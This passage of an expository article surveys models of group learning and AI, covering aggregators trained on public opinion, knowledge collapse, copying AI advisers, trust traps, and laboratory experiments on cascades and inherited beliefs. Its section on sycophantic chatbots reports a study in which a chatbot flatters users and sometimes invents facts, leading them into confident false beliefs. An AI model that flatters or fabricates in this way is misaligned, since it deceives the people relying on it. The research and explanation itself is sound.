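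A new reading, however, can safely count in full because it doesn't overlap with any earlier evidence. Suppose ten people with equally good tapes average their precisions and estimates in this way each round, and each then adds one new reading. After 100 rounds, each claims a precision of 100, but their estimates are as accurate as about 900 readings. The group is underconfident, but it keeps learning. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, ten such people who trusted each other fully ended up with the accuracy of 12.5 readings and claimed a precision of hundreds of millions.

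### An aggregator that trains on the group

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to DeGroot's model. Each person takes one unbiased reading at the start, and all readings are equally accurate. The aggregator then trains on people's opinions, and people take its output into account. Its output a changes by the rule

a(t + 1) = κ a(t) + (1 − κ) Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

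The training weights αᵢ say how strongly the data represent each person, and they add up to 1. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its previous output that the aggregator keeps each round, so a low κ means fast updating. (The paper writes ρ, which here already stands for the spectral radius.) Person i gives a weight βᵢ to the aggregator and the rest to other people:

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

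The aggregator has no reading of its own, so its first output is a weighted average of everybody's readings. People's opinions and the aggregator's output then converge to a consensus, which is again a weighted average of the starting opinions, with fixed weights. The learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of all the readings, which is the best estimate anyone could make from them.

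Most of the results concern two groups, such as a town and a village. Suppose that the town has twice as many people, and that two people from the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The paper calls this ratio homophily. The town should have 67 per cent of the influence, but without an aggregator it has 76 per cent, because its people have more contacts.

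One remedy is to train the aggregator on town and village in proportion to their populations. If both groups rely on it equally, this always helps, because under the paper's equations the town's final influence then falls between its influence without the aggregator and its share of the training weight, whatever the speed of updating. But the groups may not rely on it equally. The table shows the town's final influence when κ is 0.5 and those who use the aggregator give it a weight of 0.5.

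| Who uses the aggregator | Town has 2/3 of training weight | Town has 1/2 of training weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% | 76% |
| Both groups | 69% | 57% |
| Only the village | 79% | 75% |
| Only the town | 65% | 56% |

If only the villagers use the aggregator, proportional training makes things worse than having no aggregator. The villagers give less weight to each other and more to a system that mostly reflects the town, while the townspeople listen to the village no more than before. Cutting the town's training weight to one half corrects this case slightly but overcorrects the other two, leaving them further from 67 per cent than they were without the aggregator.

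### The threshold in updating speed

Developers seldom know exactly who uses their system or how separate the groups are. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any range of training weights improves learning for every level of homophily within a given range and every possible combination of reliance, which they call robust improvement. They prove that some range does so when κ is above a threshold, but none does when κ is below it, where the aggregator updates quickly. For any single environment that developers know exactly, some training weights always help, however fast the aggregator updates.

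The theorem covers groups that are quite separate, and its proof shows only that the threshold is at least 0.5. Under the paper's formulas, the threshold is about 0.98 for a town twice the size of the village, with homophily anywhere from 5 to 41, so the aggregator could replace only 2 per cent of its output in each round of conversation. If the developers knew that homophily was exactly 5, the threshold would be about 0.69. These figures are high partly because the definition allows for extremes, such as a town that believes only the aggregator next to a village that ignores it. If the developers knew that both groups relied on the aggregator equally, there would be no threshold.

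Acemoglu and colleagues explain the result by feedback. Current opinions already give the majority too much weight, and a fast aggregator feeds that distortion back to the people who produced it. Slowness also helps here for the simpler reason that a slow aggregator mostly keeps its first output, which is based on people's original readings, before anyone has influenced anyone. The more of that output it keeps, the closer the consensus comes to an average of those readings, weighted by the training weights. With κ at 0.99 and proportional training, the town's influence is 67 or 68 per cent in every row of the table where somebody uses the aggregator.

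The theorem also compares learning gaps without measuring their size. If two million townspeople and one million villagers all measured a table with tapes like Ana's, the two groups' averages would typically differ by 0.002 cm, so moving a tenth of the influence from one group to the other would hardly matter. This is Golub and Jackson's result again, since no individual in either group has much influence. The division of influence matters for small groups, or for large ones whose readings differ systematically because the groups have had different experiences. But in the second case the errors are not independent, and the plain average of all readings may not be the best benchmark.

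### Favouring the majority or the minority

Without an aggregator, the town's influence rises with homophily but never exceeds π²/(π² + 1), where π is the size of the town divided by the size of the village. For a town twice as large as the village, this limit is 80 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if both groups rely on the aggregator equally and the town's training weight is above this limit, the aggregator always makes learning worse, and that the learning gap with the aggregator widens as homophily rises. With a training weight above the limit, the aggregator pulls the town's influence towards a higher value than the network alone could produce.

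Favouring the village has mixed effects. Suppose the town gets 40 per cent of the training weight, everyone gives the aggregator a weight of 0.1, and κ is 0.5.

| Homophily | Town's influence without aggregator | With aggregator | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no separation) | 67% | 62% | Worse |
| 5 | 76% | 66% | Better |
| 50 | 80% | 51% | Worse |

When the groups mix freely, there is nothing to correct, so any tilt does harm. At moderate separation, the tilt cancels out most of the town's excess influence. When the groups hardly talk to each other, the aggregator becomes the main channel between them, so its training weights largely decide the outcome and the tilt overcorrects. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally if the town has less than half the training weight and reliance on the aggregator is low enough. A developer who wants to compensate for an under-represented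 group would therefore need to know how much that group already talks to everyone else.

### Local and global aggregators

The last part of the paper compares one general aggregator with two specialised, or local, ones. Each group has direct evidence about only one topic, say the bridge for the town and the well for the village. Each local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these conditions, the consensus on both topics is always closer to the truth with local aggregators than with no aggregator.

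The paper scales opinions so that the informed group starts at the correct value of 1 and the uninformed group at 0. With the same town and village and no aggregator, the consensus falls short by 0.24 on the bridge and 0.76 on the well. If people give their own group's aggregator a weight of 0.3 and the other group's a weight of 0.1, again with κ at 0.5, the shortfalls drop to 0.12 and 0.44.

A single global aggregator can't match this on both topics. It uses the same training weights for both, so the town has the same influence over opinions about the bridge as over opinions about the well. If that influence is 70 per cent, the consensus falls short by 0.3 on the bridge and 0.7 on the well. The two shortfalls add up to 1 whatever the town's influence is. With local aggregators they add up to less than 1, so the global aggregator must do worse on at least one topic.

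This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that uninformed people start with a belief of 0, which counts as much as anyone else's opinion, instead of saying they don't know. The second is that the global aggregator cannot give villagers more weight on wells than on bridges. A single general product that learned whose opinion to use on each topic would count as local in the paper's terms. The result therefore counts against using the same weights for every topic, not against large systems as such.

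### If evidence keeps arriving

The consensus in the aggregator model is final because members get no new evidence after the first round. Its errors come from giving some opinions too much influence and others too little. In the trust-matrix model, new evidence keeps arriving, but groups above the tipping point ignore it because they are too confident. The aggregator model doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether a group would ignore new evidence.

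DeGroot's rule suggests that the group would respond to new evidence. Suppose Ana measures the table again after the three have agreed, gets a reading 5 cm above the consensus, and adopts it as her opinion. Her influence is still 2/5, so the consensus moves by 2 cm, whether she does this after ten rounds or a thousand. By the definition used so far, the group isn't locked in. It may even be too easy to sway, because one new reading can outweigh a large amount of older evidence.

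To learn steadily, people have to keep giving some weight to their own evidence. If everyone keeps taking readings and always gives the average of their own at least a fixed share of the weight, say 10 per cent, the whole group reaches the truth. The reason is the same as in the trust-matrix model when agents limit how much they accept from others. This holds with or without an aggregator, at any updating speed and with any training weights. Kearns and colleagues describe a related 2012 model by Jadbabaie and others, in which people apply Bayes' rule to their own evidence and then average the result with their neighbours' beliefs. Under certain conditions, the group in that model also pools its information.

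The findings about majority and minority weighting still hold, but more weakly. Bad training weights still give some people's errors too much influence, which makes the group less accurate at any given time, but those errors now shrink as people take more readings. The case for slow updating no longer holds, because the original readings are no longer the best evidence. At κ = 0.98, more than a third of the aggregator's first output remains after 50 rounds. If people had since learned that the well was polluted, a faster aggregator would spread the news sooner.

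The local aggregators also lose some of their advantage. If townspeople keep inspecting the bridge, and villagers keep listening without treating their initial 0 as evidence, everyone eventually learns the truth about the bridge even with a global system. Specialised systems might still help them learn it sooner.

A bias in the aggregator would not fade in this way. Suppose the aggregator always reports 1 cm more than the average opinion it trains on, and people give 10 per cent of their weight to their own readings, 27 per cent to the aggregator and 63 per cent to each other. They will settle 2.7 cm above the true length, because the aggregator keeps training on opinions it has already raised and raising them again. If they gave half their weight to their own readings and divided the rest in the same proportions, the error would be 0.3 cm. The protection averaging offers therefore depends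 on how much people keep relying on their own evidence, and an aggregator that gives quick answers may lead them to gather less of it.

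## When deference cuts off or filters new evidence

The groups in the earlier models misused their evidence by counting some of it twice or letting a crowd's choices outweigh it. A group can also get stuck even if it counts all its evidence correctly, when its current belief determines what evidence it sees. For example, doctors who stop using a treatment learn nothing more about it.

### Two treatments

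The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled this problem in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998). In their model, people repeatedly choose between actions with unknown payoffs, taking whichever looks best based on their own and their neighbours' past results. Unlike people in an information cascade, they infer nothing from each other's choices. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010).

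Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients, and doctors know that a new one cures either 60 or 40 per cent. The true figure is 60. Each cure multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Doctors use the new treatment only while the odds favour it. At even odds they go back to the old one, which gives them no evidence about the new one.

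Ten doctors start at odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of a treatment, treat patients one after another and share every result immediately. If failures ever outnumber cures by two, all ten doctors reach even odds and the trials end. Let x be the chance that failures ever outnumber cures by one. This happens if the first treatment fails, which has probability 0.4, or if it succeeds and failures later gain two on cures, which has probability 0.6x². So x = 0.4 + 0.6x², and the solution that applies here is x = 2/3. The chance that failures ever lead by two is therefore (2/3)², or about 44 per cent.

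If the doctors work alone instead, each still has a 44 per cent chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is 0.03 per cent. Anyone who persists for a few hundred patients will almost certainly have enough evidence to persuade the rest once they compare results. Fewer links can therefore help because a run of bad luck doesn't stop everyone at once. In the meantime, though, about four of the ten doctors use the worse treatment. In Zollman's simulations, too, groups arranged in a ring found the better option more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took longer.

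Stubbornness can also protect a group. A doctor who abandons a new treatment only when its failures outnumber its cures by ten has a 1.7 per cent chance of doing so wrongly. But if the treatment cured only 40 per cent of patients, she would treat 50 on average before giving up, and about five more of them would have recovered on the old treatment. Zollman found that limited communication and stubbornness each help, but together they can keep a group divided for too long.

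Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings. Fewer links helped only when the problem was hard, with two nearly equal options, few researchers and little data per round. In the example, if each of the ten doctors treats ten patients before they all share their results, the group wrongly gives up only about 2 per cent of the time, so reducing communication could help only slightly. We would therefore need to know how hard a real field's problems are before recommending that its researchers communicate less.

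A group that has given up testing an option can get stuck while still unsure about it. For example, doctors who think a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one will keep thinking so if nobody tests it.

### When AI advice replaces learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI advice could reduce the supply of evidence. In the model, people need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. Anyone who studies their own case also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge, but each person's contribution is negligible, so people study only as much as their own case warrants. AI advice about the case gives them less reason to study.

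General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be its precision, E the evidence that everyone's studying adds, and Σ² the uncertainty that changes in the world add each period. Then

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

When general knowledge X is small, keeping it level takes an effort E of about Σ²X², so halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter. But people also study less when X is small, because studying a case then helps them less. If their effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, general knowledge disappears.

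The model sets the cost of effort e at e^α/α. When α is close to 1, people respond strongly to changes in the benefit of studying. Near zero knowledge, their effort is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). Knowledge recovers if α is above 1.25 and shrinks to nothing if α is below it, because effort falls more sharply with X when α is low. Halving X reduces effort by only 29 per cent at α = 2, but by 94 per cent at α = 1.125.

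Total collapse is a stable outcome only if a 10 per cent fall in the benefit of studying reduces studying by more than a third, which is a demanding condition. If people respond that strongly, there can be a tipping point in general knowledge, above which society ends up well informed and below which knowledge collapses. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and beyond some level of accuracy society can no longer stay well informed. If people respond less strongly, better advice still reduces general knowledge, but not to zero. By contrast, better pooling of what people learn always helps.

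Collapse in this model is ignorance rather than false consensus. Nobody counts evidence twice, and everyone is as unsure as they should be.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that the risk is credible but raise five objections. The model fixes the two kinds of knowledge in advance, assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, and depends on a responsiveness that nobody has measured. People have also raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and the proposed remedy, limiting the accuracy of AI advice, is politically unrealistic.

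The objection about responsiveness is the most serious because the whole result depends on responsiveness. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the first two objections in extensions of the model. Their results still hold if people can choose which kind of knowledge to pursue, unless the two kinds can be completely separated. If AI produces some general knowledge itself, some remains after a collapse. Past false alarms are weak evidence about this mechanism, and a problem can be real even if one remedy is impractical. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that the model would be refuted if people spent the effort they save on harder problems and so added to shared knowledge.

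Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model consists of identical cohorts, with no overlapping generations and no differences in preferences. Under the equation for X, differences in preferences could matter a great deal. If a few people kept studying whatever the reward and supplied 1 per cent of the former effort, they alone would preserve at least 10 per cent of the former precision, because the effort needed shrinks with the square of X, and so knowledge could not vanish.

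### Copying an adviser that copies everyone

Even without a collapse, an easy source of answers may leave people no better informed. The anthropologist Alan Rogers found in 1988 that copying others in a changing world can spread through a population without raising its average success. Copying works well while most people find things out for themselves, but as more people copy, more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who find things out for themselves.

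Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to a simulation with 1,000 people. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the best behaviour changes. People can try to discover it, which works 63 per cent of the time after allowing for a penalty for trying, or copy another person or the AI system without a penalty. The AI system always matches the population's average success. Adding it didn't change that average, even when learning from other people carried a penalty or became less reliable. Withdrawing the AI system whenever it was likely to do worse than people's own learning didn't raise the average either.

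The average did rise when people checked what they had copied and, if it failed, tried to learn the answer alone. If copying and learning alone each work 63 per cent of the time, trying the second when the first fails brings the success rate to 86 per cent. In another version, each use of the AI system made a person 10 per cent worse at learning alone, and the population settled at a lower level of success. Success recovered after the AI system was phased out.

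*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) derives the outcome exactly for a similar model. A right answer is worth 1, finding it yourself costs c, and asking the AI system costs nothing. If people keep using both options, the two must be equally good, so the AI system's accuracy settles at 1 − c. At c = 0.3, it is right 70 per cent of the time, and people are as well off as they were without it. If 5 per cent of facts change between versions of the AI system, and people write all the text it learns from, 12 per cent of people must keep finding answers themselves to maintain that accuracy. If the AI system writes half the text, that share doubles.

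Checking changes this result if it is easy enough. If a check subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Le also shows that the strict paradox requires learning to be equally hard for everyone. When it isn't, people who find learning especially hard gain from the AI system. Le tested how successive language models lose knowledge, but not how real users choose between asking an AI system and finding out for themselves.

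Under other assumptions, access to AI leaves people worse off on average. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model pairs of people who share the benefits of joint work. AI output gets worse as more people use it, because later models train on it. With one set of parameter values, everyone works without AI at first and gets a payoff of 2.5. Once AI is available, half the people use it and the average payoff falls to 2.25. Each user saves effort, but their partner bears part of the loss in quality.

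The populations in Rogers' model don't lock in, because people go back to finding things out for themselves when copying is no longer worthwhile. They can only do this if they notice the change. If people in Le's example overestimate the AI system's accuracy by ten percentage points, they keep asking it until it is right only 60 per cent of the time, and their average payoff falls to about 0.61, which is lower than it was without the system.

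### Satisfied users

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a trust trap, in which people keep using an assistant because its values match theirs, even though neither their values nor the assistant's still suit their circumstances. In the paper's model, values are points in a space, and circumstances determine which point is best at any time. How much people use the assistant depends only on how well its values match their own.

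Under the default settings, in each step users move 5 per cent of the way towards the best point and 10 per cent of the way towards the assistant's picture of them. The assistant moves 10 per cent of the way towards the user. If circumstances drift steadily in one direction, a user stays 20 steps behind them without an assistant and 40 steps behind with one. But the assistant is only 10 steps behind the user, close enough that the user consults it 99.8 per cent of the time. Satisfied users have little reason to send corrections, since the assistant describes their values almost perfectly. Even if they did, the assistant would learn only about the users, because it has no other source of information.

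Flattery makes this worse by hiding any remaining mismatch. Still, the model mostly describes delay, since all users eventually close the gap after a sudden change if circumstances then stay the same. Its equations imply that users without an assistant close half the gap in about 14 steps, users under the default settings in about 25, and users whose assistant has five times the default influence in about 80.

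In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) considers how much people check AI systems' answers. Users choose among five strategies, ranging from accepting answers by default to reconstructing every argument themselves. They switch according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much work checking takes. Users who mainly want to produce a lot may end up in "throughput lock-in", where they rarely check, so they rarely find errors and see no reason to check more. For example, if 10 per cent of answers are wrong and someone checks five in every hundred, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five are right.

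Hila argues that these individual choices can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose one member of a ten-person team loses 3 points by doing a check, and every member, including the checker, gains 1 point from it. The checker loses 2 points overall, but the team gains 7. Shared rules about checking could solve this. Hila describes how users might behave but gives no data on how many behave in each way.

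### A chatbot that selects what the user hears

A chatbot can also filter evidence by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. The claim is true, but the user initially gives it a 50 per cent chance of being true.

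In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the truth. Its sycophancy, π, ranges from 0 (impartial) to 1 (always flattering). With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π and counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds.

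The user applies Bayes' rule perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each message therefore changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, and her confidence in the falsehood passes 99 per cent once messages supporting it outnumber those against it by 12. The table gives her chance of ever reaching that level, calculated from the model's equations with no limit on the length of the conversation, so the rates within 100 rounds cannot be higher.

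| Sycophancy (π) | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot only selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

In the simulations, when the chatbot could invent facts, the rate reached 50 per cent at π = 1 and was clearly above the impartial chatbot's rate even at π = 0.1. A chatbot that inserted random falsehoods regardless of the user's opinion did less damage. Flattery is worse because an early run of misleading messages makes the user more likely to voice the false opinion, and the chatbot then gives more support for it.

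This can produce lock-in. A user who is almost sure of the falsehood states it nearly every time. If the chatbot can invent facts, only a share 0.6(1 − π) of its messages then favour the truth, which is less than half once π exceeds 1/6. If the chatbot can report only true facts, it has to report one that favours the truth when both facts do, which happens 36 per cent of the time. The falsehood then sustains itself once π exceeds about 0.42. The measured values of π are above both thresholds, although the thresholds depend on how informative the facts are.

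Chandra and colleagues also tested an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works and starts out considering every level of π equally likely. She watches how often it agrees with her and discounts its messages accordingly. This greatly reduced the rate of spirals, but not to the level seen with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot could invent facts, the rate was clearly above that level for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and declined once π reached 0.6 because heavy flattery is easy to recognise. A chatbot that selected which true facts to share was harder to detect, and misled informed users more often than one that invented facts.

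"Ideal Bayesian" therefore covers two different cases. The first user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about her source, like the naive followers who treat every choice in a herd as independent. The informed user makes no false assumption, so Eyster and Rabin's 1-in-99 limit for rational people applies to her when averaged over all levels of π. She can still end up believing something false because all her evidence comes through the chatbot, and agreement from a mildly sycophantic chatbot looks much like agreement from an impartial one that happened to find supporting facts.

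### Bringing in evidence from outside

Some of these traps open with a single batch of outside evidence, while others close again unless the supply continues.

| Trap | One batch of outside evidence | Steady supply |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned treatment | Can restart trials, which may stop again | Leads everyone to the better treatment |
| Knowledge collapse | Works only if a tipping point exists and knowledge passes it | Prevents total loss |
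| Copying an AI system | Wears off as facts change | Raises accuracy only if the supply is large |
| Trust trap | Speeds up a recovery already under way | Shortens the delay |
| Unchecked delegation | Works if it shows users errors they had missed | Keeps trust in line with accuracy |
| Sycophantic chatbot | Seldom enough once the user is very sure | Works if it outweighs the flattery |

The abandoned treatment is the easiest case. The doctors stopped at even odds, so one cure reported from another hospital is enough to make them try again. They then have a two-in-three chance of giving up again, but further reports can get them to resume each time.

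After a knowledge collapse, the AI advice that discouraged learning remains available. The MIT Stone Center, summarising work by Acemoglu and colleagues, describes a policy that would suspend AI agents until knowledge recovers past the tipping point, then permanently cap their accuracy. Without the cap, knowledge could decline again.

In Le's model, outside evidence can replace people's own efforts to find things out. In the example where 12 per cent of the text had to come from people who found things out, an outside supply of less than 12 per cent makes the AI system more accurate at first. More people then stop finding things out, and its accuracy returns to 70 per cent. Only a supply above 12 per cent raises accuracy permanently. With a supply of 30 per cent, the system would be right about 85 per cent of the time even if nobody else found anything out.

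The user of a sycophantic chatbot needs evidence that doesn't pass through it. Suppose she also takes readings from an independent source, and 60 per cent of them point to the truth. At π = 0.5, if the chatbot can invent facts, she needs more than two readings per chatbot message to reverse a firm false belief. If the chatbot can state only true facts, she needs slightly more than one reading for every five messages.

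## Experiments with people

The newcomers in the town with the well follow their models exactly, but real people may trust each other more or less than the newcomers do. Researchers have tested this in the laboratory, where they know the right answer and control what each person sees.

### Cascades that break

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested cascades with two urns that held two kinds of ball in opposite proportions. Six players, who didn't know which urn was in use, each drew a ball in private, then took turns guessing the urn in public. They earned money if they were right. A player's ball matched the urn's majority two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made copying rational. But when a player's own ball contradicted the cascade, they guessed against the cascade more than a quarter of the time,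 although copying was more likely to be right.

Sequences of six guesses are too short to show what happens after someone goes against the earlier guesses. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with sequences of 20 and 40 guesses. The participants were students at Caltech and UCLA, who earned $1 for a right guess and 10 cents for a wrong one. The table gives results from the 2004 working version, which covers 322 sequences. Theory predicts that each sequence will have one cascade, which will last to the end.

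| A ball is right | Guesses per sequence | Sequences with an unbroken cascade | Cascades per sequence | After a wrong cascade broke, the next was right | After a right cascade broke, the next was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 5 of 116 | 3.5 | 23% | 7% |
| 56% | 40 | 0 of 56 | 7.5 | 11% | 6% |
| 67% | 20 | 12 of 90 | 3.0 | 31% | 9% |
| 67% | 40 | 8 of 60 | 3.7 | 20% | 1% |

In 84 per cent of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. A break therefore gave later players information, and their own draws began to affect their choices again. Cascades switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse, which is the self-correction in the paper's title.

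Correction was slow, however. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was also wrong about four times in five, and in two sequences every player guessed wrong. Cascades also broke less often when the evidence was stronger. In one extra session, where a ball indicated the right answer 75 per cent of the time, 28 of 30 sequences contained a cascade that never broke. Stronger evidence makes a cascade less likely to be wrong, but a wrong one may last longer.

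Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks by assuming that people make mistakes, especially when a mistake would lose them little, and that everyone knows this. Every choice then reveals a little about the chooser's ball, and in an endless sequence of choices, beliefs approach the truth with probability one. The model fitted better when it also allowed for people overrating their own evidence. On average, they treated one ball as if it were about two and a half, so a ball that favours one urn by 2 to 1 counted as if it favoured that urn by 5.5 to 1. Overrating one's own evidence is a mistake for the individual, but it speeds up the group's learning because people's choices then reveal more about their evidence.

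### How far people discount others

People who want to be right should go against their own ball whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player went against their own ball only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. He estimated that people followed others in only 44 per cent of the cases where they should have.

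Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in this calculation. To work out when following others earned players more, Weizsäcker estimated from the data how often private evidence had been right, although the players knew the true rate. The estimate can differ a lot from the true rate by chance. In four versions of the game, his method implied that the first player, who has nobody to follow, should bet against their own evidence.

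Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the true rates, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Most of these decisions were also in Weizsäcker's data. The share of people who followed others when that was the better choice rose to 60 per cent, and the odds at which the average player followed others against their own evidence fell to about 1.6 to 1. When people's own evidence was the better guide, they followed it 92 per cent of the time.

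They also calculated that people earned 87 per cent of what they could have earned when following others was best. But tossing a coin would already earn 77 per cent of the maximum if the best choice is right 65 per cent of the time. In both analyses, people give too much weight to their own evidence and too little to other people's choices.

In the trust-matrix model, this habit would lower the spectral radius and make lock-in less likely. But the players had good reason to trust their evidence, since they had drawn the ball themselves and knew how reliable it was. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has little evidence of their own to overrate. The players also couldn't state how confident they were, so these experiments can't show whether stated confidence would have grown as it passed from person to person.

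### A planted belief handed down

*The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture* (Jacobs and Campbell, 1961) used an illusion in which a small, motionless light in a dark room appears to drift. People in small groups said aloud how far they thought the light had moved. Without interference, they settled on about 4 inches. In other groups, up to three of the first members were working for the researchers and claimed to see 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, called a generation, a newcomer replaced one member. Eventually only ordinary participants remained to pass the belief on.

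Newcomers raised their estimates to fit in, but each tended to give slightly lower estimates than the people they had learned from. Traces of the exaggeration lasted for about four or five generations after the last plant had left. The number of plants made little difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that the strongest version, with three plants and one newcomer, might produce a belief that would persist without weakening.

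MacNeil and Sherif argued in a 1976 follow-up, *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, that the planted belief had been too extreme and too exact to survive. They tried two wider ranges, 9 to 15 inches and 15 to 21 inches, with teenage boys in groups of four. Each boy made 30 judgements per generation. The table starts with the first generation that contained no plants.

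| Generation without plants | Moderate belief: judgements still in the planted range | Average estimate (inches) | Extreme belief: judgements still in the planted range | Average estimate (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 | 63% | 15.9 |
| 2 | 83% | 10.6 | 28% | 13.1 |
| 4 | 72% | 9.9 | 5% | 8.2 |
| 6 | 37% | 8.2 | 1% | 7.0 |
| 8 | 27% | 7.3 | 2% | 6.5 |

By the fourth generation, none of the boys in the room had ever heard a planted participant speak, so they had learned the belief only from each other. Yet 72 per cent of the judgements were still in the moderate range. The extreme belief faded so fast that, from the fourth generation on, groups that had started with it gave lower estimates than groups that had started with the moderate belief.

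Groups without planted members gave answers averaging about 4.75 inches over eight generations. The excess over that average shrank by about an eighth per generation when the planted belief was moderate and by nearly a quarter when it was extreme. These rates are rough, because the researchers ran only two groups in each condition.

Neither planted belief was irreversible, even in the weakest of the three senses. Nobody told the boys that the plants had lied, and the groups changed neither their rules nor whom they listened to. Each newcomer looked at the light and gave some weight to what he saw. This steady use of private evidence also protects groups whose members average their opinions.

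However, the light never moved, so the "natural" estimate of 4 or 5 inches was also a false consensus. It stayed about the same for all eight generations because new members saw the same illusion and couldn't correct it. Replacing members removes an error that came from other people, but not one that everyone's own evidence supports.

An arbitrary practice can also last when people have no reason to change it. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three people, without talking, each had to pick a number so that the three numbers added up to a target. The researchers gave each group a procedure. Groups dropped complicated procedures by the fourth generation but kept easy ones for all eleven generations, although other procedures were just as easy. As with driving on one side of the road, the survival of an easy procedure doesn't show that anyone was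 ignoring evidence.

MacNeil and Sherif concede that the boys had no stake in how far a light moved. People often identify with their political and religious beliefs, and in those areas a newcomer may suffer for saying what he thinks.

### Estimates that people share

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on subjects such as geography and crime. The students sat in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual answers for others, and no information for the rest.

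When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. The true value also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range or outside it, so the range would have been less useful to an outsider trying to estimate the true value.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the number of calories in a meal from a photograph. People answered alone and then revised their answers twice. In decentralised networks of 40, each person saw the average answer of four others, and the group's average estimate became more accurate. In centralised networks, everyone saw the answer of one central person, and the group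 moved towards that person's first answer, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth.

A small example shows why influence matters. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people say 100, 130 and 160, which averages 130.

| How they revise | New answers | New average |
|---|---|---|
| All move halfway to the average | 115, 130, 145 | 130 |
| The same, but the first person moves only a tenth of the way | 103, 130, 145 | 126 |
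| The others move halfway to the first person, who stays put | 100, 115, 130 | 115 |
| The others move halfway to the third person, who stays put | 130, 145, 160 | 145 |

In the first row, the spread halves, the average stays the same and the truth falls outside the range, much as Lorenz and colleagues observed. In the second, the group improves because its most accurate member is the least willing to revise their answer. Becker and colleagues also found that people whose first answers were closer to the truth revised less, which gave them more influence on the result. The last two rows show how a central person can affect the group, and why Golub and Jackson's condition rules out anyone who keeps a large share of the influence.

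Network shape cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies, because the students in Zurich had no central person either and all saw the same information about the whole group. A decentralised network prevents one person's error from dominating, but the group improves only if accurate members also resist changing their answers. That may have happened less in Zurich, although with only 12 groups a modest improvement would also have been hard to detect.

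Neither study tested lock-in directly, because nobody received new evidence about the questions after the first round. An experimenter could test it by letting a group agree on an estimate, giving its members good evidence against it, and comparing how much they change their estimates with how much people who had answered alone change theirs. The rise in confidence that Lorenz and colleagues found suggests that the group's members would change theirs less.

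### An AI system trained on slightly biased people

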